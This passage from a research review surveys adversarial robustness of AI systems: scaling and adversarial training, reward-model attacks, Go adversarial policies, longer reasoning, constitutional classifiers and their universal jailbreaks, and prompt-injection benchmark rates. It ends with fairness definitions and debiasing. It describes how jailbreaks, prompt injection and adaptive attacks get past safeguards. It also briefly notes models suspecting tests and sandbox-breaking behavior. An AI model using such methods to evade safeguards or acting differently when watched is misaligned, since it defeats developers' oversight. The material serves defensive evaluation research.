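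Howe and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, not with a copy that received the same number of extra rounds on ordinary examples. That control would be stricter, but a few thousand more ordinary emails probably wouldn't explain a drop from 90% to 20%. A bigger limitation is that the models only choose between two labels. The researchers also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models that write free text, and the larger ones were consistently harder to break. But the developer had already given those models safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

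### How far the protection reaches

The training attack searched for ten tokens to add at the end of a text. Howe and colleagues then tested whether the protection carried over to other attacks:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search, tokens at the end | Same search with twice as many steps | Protected | Protected |
| Guided search, tokens at the end | A weaker search method | Protected | Protected |
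| Guided search, tokens at the end | Tokens 90% of the way through | Improved slowly or stalled | Mostly protected |
| Guided search, tokens at the end | Tokens at the beginning | Not reliably protected | Not reliably protected |
| Random tokens at the end | Guided search, tokens at the end | Some protection | Less than small models |

Larger models withstood the attack better when the added tokens moved a little. This suggests that they had learned something more general than "ignore the last ten tokens", though not general enough to cover the beginning of a text. (Howe and colleagues tested tokens at the beginning only once per model, because the test took a lot of compute.) In the last row, attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models but changed less for large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models relied on a simple way to detect odd endings, and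 that large models needed harder examples to improve further.

Robustness training also generalises narrowly in image networks. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, it learned to handle patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not patterns in new colours.

Training on one kind of attack can make another kind easier. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared Qwen3-4B, a chat model, with a version whose developers had given it extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. After this training, an attack that rewrote requests in ordinary language succeeded within ten attempts 75% of the time, down from 98%. Ready-made templates worked about as well as before (83%, down from 86%). But a computed string of tokens, which looks nothing like ordinary language, succeeded 67% of the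 time, up from 36%. A developer who tested only with rewritten requests would have seen a clear improvement and missed this increase.

### Models that score other models

The same weaknesses matter in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training in effect searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, as an adversarial attack would, so if the reward model overrates some bad answers, the language model will learn to produce more of them.

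There is little direct evidence on how reward models' robustness changes with size. The closest evidence comes from two tasks in Howe and colleagues' study, where a model picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on harmlessness, but not clearly on helpfulness. Even without an attack, these were the hardest tasks in the study, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either.

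In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested several kinds of adversarial training on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. They gave attackers up to 512 steps to make a rejected answer outscore a preferred one, and separately tried inserting an irrelevant sentence to raise a good answer's score. Training on crude edits, such as misspelled or repeated words, cut the success rate of such edits from 93% to 67%, but cut that of inserted sentences only from 2.3% to 1.8%. Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.03%, but crude edits still succeeded 85% of the time.

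A mixture of methods gave broader protection, though not against everything. Crude edits then succeeded 63% of the time and inserted sentences 0.03% of the time. Swapping in plausible words still worked 97% of the time, but took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

Tamber and colleagues also reused their settings from the 3-billion-parameter model on one with 8 billion. An AI judge preferred language models trained with the more robust 8-billion-parameter reward model over those trained with the ordinary one, by 46.5% to 42.5% in one comparison and 45.8% to 38.9% in another, and the rest were ties. The method therefore seems to have kept some practical value at a slightly larger size. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they don't report how often direct attacks on the larger reward model succeeded.

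### When attacker and defender both spend more

A defence that works today may fail against an attacker with ten times the computing power. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer does more adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales the results lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k \, C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

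where $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence obliges the attacker to double too. At an invented slope of 0.5, doubling the defence obliges the attacker to spend only $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$ times as much, and the developer has to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the slope was below 1.

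A slope below 1 means that the resources an attacker needs grow more slowly than the developer's, though the attacker may still need more. The developer carries out adversarial training once, while the attacker's figure covers a single input and applies again to each new one. But many attackers can share a successful method, and some need to succeed only once.

Larger models might still reverse the attacker's advantage, because their lines lie higher on the chart. Suppose a developer moves to a model ten times as large and uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training. If the slope is 0.5 and the line stays where it was, the attacker needs only 3.16 times as much compute as before. If the larger model's line lies four times higher, the attacker needs 12.6 times as much, a bigger increase than the developer's. Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run if the lines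 keep rising as models grow.

Much of such a shift could arise because a larger model takes more compute to run. If the larger model needed the same number of training rounds and attack steps as the smaller one, both sides would use ten times as much compute, and the larger model's line would be 3.16 times higher even though neither side had gained an advantage. In the example, only the remaining factor of about 1.26 comes from the attack itself becoming harder.

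There is some evidence of a real gain in robustness from scale, but it is mixed. Before any adversarial training, larger Pythia models needed more attack steps than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. After a little adversarial training, larger models in both families were harder to attack, even when Howe and colleagues measured the attack as a share of each model's pretraining compute, which largely cancels the extra compute each step takes on a larger model. The trend would have to continue well beyond 12 billion parameters to matter for leading systems. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, though a developer who wanted that model for other reasons would use that compute anyway.

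### How much of the extra cost is just size

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to attack chat models successfully. They increased the number of attempts until an attack had succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests, which they call 50% risk. From the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion, the computation needed rose about 20-fold for an attack that searches for an effective string of tokens, but only 2.8-fold for a less compute-intensive attack that uses ready-made templates. They conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against the token search and little against the templates.

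However, the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute. The search runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so nearly all of its compute grows with the target's size. The template attack runs the target once, and most of its compute goes to a separate model with 8 billion parameters that judges whether the answer is harmful, which takes the same compute whatever the target.

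The study's cost formulas allow a rough separation. The table below assumes a search prompt of 100 tokens, an answer of 250 and a judge's input of about 500, with costs in trillions of operations:

| | 0.5B model | 7B model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: reported cost of 50% risk | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Search: estimated cost of one step | 21 | 208 | 10 times |
| Templates: reported cost of 50% risk | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |
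| Templates: estimated cost of one step | 8 | 12 | 1.4 times |

For both attacks, dividing the reported compute by the estimated compute per step gives about one step for the small model and two for the large one. On this estimate, most of the gap between 20 times and 2.8 times comes from how often each attack runs the target model, and very little from a difference in how well the larger model resists. The estimate depends on the length of the judge's input. Ehghaghi and colleagues give an average of about 2,000 tokens, but at that length a single judgement would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the reported total for the template attack on the small model. A length of about 500 tokens fits their totals much better.

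Success rates after ten attempts, which don't depend on cost, fell from 99% to 73% for the search but only from 99% to 94% for the templates. Larger size therefore seems to have improved robustness moderately against the search and very little against the templates.

Attackers can also avoid running the search on a large model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer one. The strings succeeded 15% of the time within ten steps, but the rate soon levelled off. This method is therefore much weaker than a direct attack, but it uses a fraction of the compute and doesn't require access to the larger model's parameters.

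### Superhuman Go programs

All the language models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Go is a good place to test whether simple weaknesses remain in a system far better than people at its task. The rules limit what an attacker can do, programs learn by playing against an opponent, and the best programs are much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. During training, the opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's parameters. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

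The adversary was a weak Go player that lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo didn't recognize as a danger until too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues' first adversary had tricked KataGo into ending games too early. They added a rule to prevent that and trained a new adversary, which found the ring strategy.

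KataGo's developers then began training it on positions from the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. A program gets stronger when it examines more positions before each move, so the results depend on how much of this search it may do:

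| Defence | New adversary's wins, 512 positions per move | New adversary's wins, 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| A different kind of network | Not reported | 78% |

The two figures in each row come from different adversaries. None of the defences withstood the new adversaries, and training a successful adversary often took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program it beat. The adversary behind the 81% figure used less than 5% as much, and the one behind the 42% figure used 26%.

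The defences did help. After training on positions from the ring attack, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. The program that went through nine rounds usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, where the original adversary had beaten an undefended KataGo in 97% of games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that the protection doesn't extend to variations of the attack.

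Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. People who know about the ring can handle these variations just as easily, but KataGo had seen many examples and still hadn't learned the general idea. The vision transformer failed too, so the original network design is unlikely to have been the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training through self-play. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never see a position that exposes its mistake.

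These results are strong evidence against the idea that skill brings robustness, because most of the usual explanations for a lack of robustness don't apply to Go. They are weaker evidence against adversarial training, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited Tseng and colleagues to nine rounds. They think a program might be able to learn a complete defence if finding varied attacks took less computing power.

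The amount of computation the attackers used is also harder to translate to language models. KataGo's training would have taken a single graphics processor over 15,000 days. A university group could manage a few per cent of that, but not a few per cent of the computation used to train a leading language model. But an attacker may not need to train anything on that scale, as the ready-made templates in *Risk Under Pressure* show.

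## Robustness: defences that act while the model runs

Adversarial training changes a model before anyone uses it, but two defences that arrived with general-purpose models work during use. Developers can let a reasoning model work for longer before it answers, or add separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They can also switch either defence off and repeat the same attacks, which gives them an untreated control, something otherwise rare for large models.

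### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used on each prompt. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them about the attacks.

In the simplest tests, a model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a chosen answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't work out the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers also tested prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that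 a model reads during a task, such as a web page. Longer reasoning cut the success rate of these attacks to zero in most settings.

These tasks have clear right answers, and the results were worse on tasks that don't. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain information on harmful topics, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since much of the information also has harmless uses and giving it may not break the developer's policy. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but someone still has to write the rule clearly. Longer reasoning also failed to stop the strongest attackers, who had direct access to the model's internals and no limit on how they used that access. Ordinary users of a closed model don't have such access.

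Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

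### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI's tests assumed that attackers see only the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and tested twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, limiting their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

The open models behaved much like OpenAI's when judged by their final answers. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any model. But longer reasoning made the results worse when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unwanted content. R1-Qwen-14B's score on planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

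Their explanation is a simple one about probability. If each token of reasoning has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, then for $L$ tokens

$$\Pr(\text{at least one such token}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal comes partly from the two measures defining failure differently. A model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning, reject it and answer correctly, which is a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. Wu and colleagues caution that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a secret key, one appearance in visible reasoning is enough. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because agents can use tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

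### Extra reasoning helps robust models more

Images were another exception in OpenAI's tests. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of altered photographs, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning shown. The paper suggests that a model can't follow a rule about an input it can't interpret properly. If so, extra computation should help most when training has already made the model fairly robust to the kind of input under attack.

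They tested the idea on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. They instructed each version to ignore any text in the picture, then measured how close an attacker came to forcing a chosen reply. The instruction made the extensively trained version much harder to attack, made no lasting difference to the moderately trained one, and made the version without adversarial training easier to attack. There were only two runs per condition, but a test of longer reasoning gave a similar result. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. When given an altered picture of a weevil, the adversarially trained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original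 model mentioned it four times, said it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

It therefore seems unwise to drop adversarial training just because newer models can reason. How much robustness a developer gains from that reasoning may depend on adversarial training.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even when the main model would have complied. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains such classifiers:

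1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples, and another model adds new attacks.
4. Developers train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

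The method is fairly easy to reuse, because a developer can cover a new kind of harm by changing the list and generating new examples. The main difficulty is setting the threshold, since a strict one blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and paid for successes. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service.

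A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The paid attackers hadn't targeted this version, so the impressive result against people came from a different system than the one with acceptable increases in refusals and computation.

People later found serious weaknesses in classifiers of this design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four universal jailbreaks against an older pair of classifiers and compare that pair with three replacements. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions.

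| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older pair = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

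These defences now clearly need much less computation. The last system starts with a probe of the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other groups that found probes useful as a low-compute first screen. A probe depends on the internals of one model, though, so developers would normally have to train a new one for each new model.

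The gain in robustness is less certain. If the last system were only as good as the one above it in the table, attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. Even against the older pair, they would find so few about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the payments. No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

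Attacks that evade classifiers can also make the model less accurate. Two attacks of the kind that worked on the older pair of classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This offers protection for now, but a more capable model might lose less of its ability under the same attack.

There is some evidence that classifiers improve as the models behind them do. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that Anthropic has also begun asking Claude to assess each conversation after answering. By the company's figures, this adds less than 2% to computing costs and flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of safe ones. When researchers left some kinds of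 fraud and cyberattack out of the training data, the system still caught 90% of them. It flags conversations for people to review rather than blocking them, which is sensible because if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are classifiers that developers can add to their own systems. The most accurate one, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

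One possible cause is that the public prompts, or very similar ones, were in its training data. But the new prompts were also meant to be harder, with harmful requests in plausible professional settings, so the drop doesn't reflect unfamiliarity alone. The public collections also contained about 500 harmless prompts, which a guardrail gets right even if it lets nearly everything through. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, yet Young's totals imply that it caught roughly 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard-8B caught still fell by well over 50 percentage points.

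Young also found that smaller guardrails beat larger ones in two product families, the opposite of Sharma and colleagues' result. Sharma and colleagues' comparison is the better test of the effect of size because they used the same training data at every size.

Any fixed set of prompts has a more basic limitation. Let $r(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against a defence, $A$ the set of all attacks open to an attacker, and $S$ the much smaller set in the test. Then

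$$\max_{a \in S} r(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} r(a)$$

The test result is at most the left side, but a determined attacker tries to reach the right side. A developer who tunes a defence on known attacks lowers the left side but may not change the right side.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two defences that relied on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

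The researchers deliberately used plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. A defence that fails their test may still deter a casual attacker. But a buyer can learn very little from a near-zero attack success rate on old prompts. Anthropic's trials with paid attackers are more informative because the participants knew how the system was built and could adapt their approach, although their time and rewards were limited.

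### Newer models on the same tests

Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful recent comparison uses a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Figures from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give these success rates within 15 attempts:

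| Developer | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% |

Anthropic's newer model did clearly better than its predecessor, but OpenAI's did about as well as its predecessor, so a new generation isn't automatically more robust. The most capable version of GPT-5.6, Sol, was also the most robust. Willison (2026) notes that developers now train their leading models specifically to resist these attacks, which may explain more of Anthropic's gain than general capability does. Small models can improve too. One example is Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October and covered in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

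A success rate for one attempt can badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, not 63%, so some situations seem to be much safer than others. The setting matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on, as VentureBeat reported from the model's system card.

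Anthropic tested browser attacks on its models with and without added safeguards. With safeguards off, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%, according to VentureBeat, so they prevented about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against it. Turning reasoning off while keeping the safeguards on lowered the rate from 0.5% to zero. That difference is tiny, but it is in the opposite direction from OpenAI's experiments with o1.

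Opus 5 then had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. This result is compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, and it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Willison made the same point about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, and he still advised against using such systems where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Its resistance to misuse by users did not improve in the same way. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak of the full system, but it had set its cyber classifiers to block more than usual while it worked on reducing false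 alarms.

By November, Anthropic was blocking about 55% fewer requests to Claude Fable 5.2 than it had to Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested the underlying model before release, but the claim that the safeguards are as robust as before comes from Anthropic. Suspicions of being in a test also appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model.

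## Fairness: constraints and debiasing methods

People disagree about what a fair classifier should do because several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. The conflict is mathematical, so it will also hold for any future system that makes imperfect predictions about people. Methods for enforcing a definition have carried over less well to more capable systems, mostly because they need a fixed task, known groups and recorded outcomes.

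### Definitions of group fairness

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag patients who may have a disease. Let $A$ be a patient's group, $Y$ whether the patient has the disease, and $\hat{Y}$ whether the classifier flags the patient, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Definitions of group fairness require some error or decision rate to be equal across groups, but they differ in which rate.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

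$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The classifier then has to catch the same share of ill patients and wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones in every group.

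Calibration by group applies to a classifier that gives a risk score $S$, and requires the score to mean what it appears to mean in both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=1) = s$$

In each group, about 70% of patients with a score of 0.7 should have the disease. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged patients in each group have the disease.

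These definitions were at odds in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were correct at about the same rate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both findings can be true, and that the second largely explains the first.

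### Why the definitions conflict

In this invented example, half of the hospital's older patients have the disease but only a fifth of the younger ones do:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 100 |
| Have the disease | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy and flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
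| Share of healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but healthy older patients are four times as likely as healthy younger ones to get a false alarm. The hospital could equalise the false alarm rates by flagging 16 healthy younger patients instead of 4, but then only half of the flags for younger patients would be right.

No cleverer choice of patients avoids this. Chouldechova uses an identity that follows from counting the four possible results:

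$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here FPR is the share of healthy patients the classifier wrongly flags, $p$ is the share of the group with the disease (its base rate), PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of ill patients the classifier misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

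Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated in each group and also have the same average in both groups for ill people, and likewise for healthy people, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. It can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies to any way of producing scores, including a doctor's judgment, a language model or a simple formula.

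Better prediction shrinks the conflict. If the classifier caught 95% of ill patients in each group, and 95% of the patients it flagged in each group were ill, false alarms would affect 5% of healthy older patients and 1.25% of healthy younger ones. The gap would fall from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but the ratio would still be four to one because it depends only on the base rates. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With equal PPV and FNR, any imperfect tool would give Black defendants about 1.6 times the false-alarm rate of white defendants.

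Greater accuracy doesn't bring about demographic parity, since even a perfect classifier would flag 50 older patients and 20 younger ones. A prediction can only be perfect relative to a recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, so a perfect predictor would also reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest. Someone still has to choose between fairness definitions, although the choice matters less for some people when the system is more capable.

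### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Developers who have chosen a definition of fairness can intervene at several points. They can change the data, for example by adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) applies data augmentation to a heart-failure algorithm and evaluates the result by calculating losses separately for each group. This requires a recorded outcome and a known group for every patient in the test.

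Another option is to change what training rewards. In adversarial debiasing, a second classifier tries to work out each person's group from the main model's internal activity, and the main model learns to do its task while making the second classifier fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\phi}\; \big[\, J_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, J_{\text{group}}(\theta, \phi) \,\big]$$

Training adjusts the second classifier's parameters $\phi$ to lower its loss $J_{\text{group}}$, and the main model's parameters $\theta$ to raise it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much raising $J_{\text{group}}$ counts in the main model's training. The formula requires a task with a loss function and training examples labelled by group.

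Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues' method does this for equalised odds. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains that the method assumes a yes-or-no task, two groups and a known group for every person. If the hospital in the example has only the classifier's flags, it can pick a fifth of younger patients at random, ignore the classifier for them, and instead flag four-fifths of them and clear the others. On average, 16 ill and 16 healthy younger patients are then flagged, so both error rates match those of older patients. This doesn't help older patients, and it gives younger ones four times as many false alarms. With finer scores or a better model, the hospital could probably find a less wasteful solution, but equalised odds alone doesn't require one.

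A general-purpose model supplies few of the things that these methods need:

| Point of intervention | What it needs | What a general-purpose model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A known task, with groups and outcomes for the examples | Mixed text, mostly without either |
| Training | A cost for the task, and group labels | A cost for predicting text, which isn't the cost of a hiring or medical error |
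| Threshold | A score or decision, known groups and later outcomes | Free text, unless the user asks for a score or decision |

Fairness constraints can still be applied when someone uses a general-purpose model for one fixed decision. An employer could check demographic parity from the model's yes-or-no answers, as in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Equalised odds would be harder to check, because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. These methods therefore transfer better to particular applications than to the underlying model. Each application needs its own data and check, which is a lot of work for a model with thousands of uses.

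### A different hospital, or a different ward

A model may become less fair when it is used on a different population, even if the task stays the same. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on photographs from clinics in two American states to recognise skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other patients from the same clinics, but by as much as 12.86 points on patients in Colombia.

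They also tested a mitigation on a model they trained with records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, both in the general units that supplied the training data and in the specialised heart units. Adjusting the predictions for equalised odds cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 in the heart units. The violation of equalised odds in the heart units also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16.

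Whether a fairness result carries over depends on what has changed. Equalised odds carries over if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among people with the same group and outcome. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies this to a disease that becomes more common in one group while looking the same in each patient. In the invented hospital, suppose the share of younger patients with the disease rises from 20% to 40%. The classifier still catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, so equalised odds would carry over exactly. But it now flags 35 younger patients instead of 20, which would change demographic parity, and 91% of those flags are right instead of 80%, which would change predictive parity.

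In the case Schrouff and colleagues studied, several things changed at once. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and sent different sets of photographs. Proofs that cover one kind of change are little help there, and the researchers advise collecting some data early from the places where a hospital expects to use the model.

Newer work has not solved this problem. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticises earlier methods for covering only particular kinds of change or requiring advance knowledge of the new population. It proposes training a classifier to remain stable when the mix of groups changes. This seems useful for a clinic whose patients get older, but it wouldn't cover a change in how staff take the photographs.

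### Erasing group information from a model

Some methods try to work across tasks by removing group information from the model's internal representations. If a representation contained nothing about gender, no later use of it could discriminate by gender.

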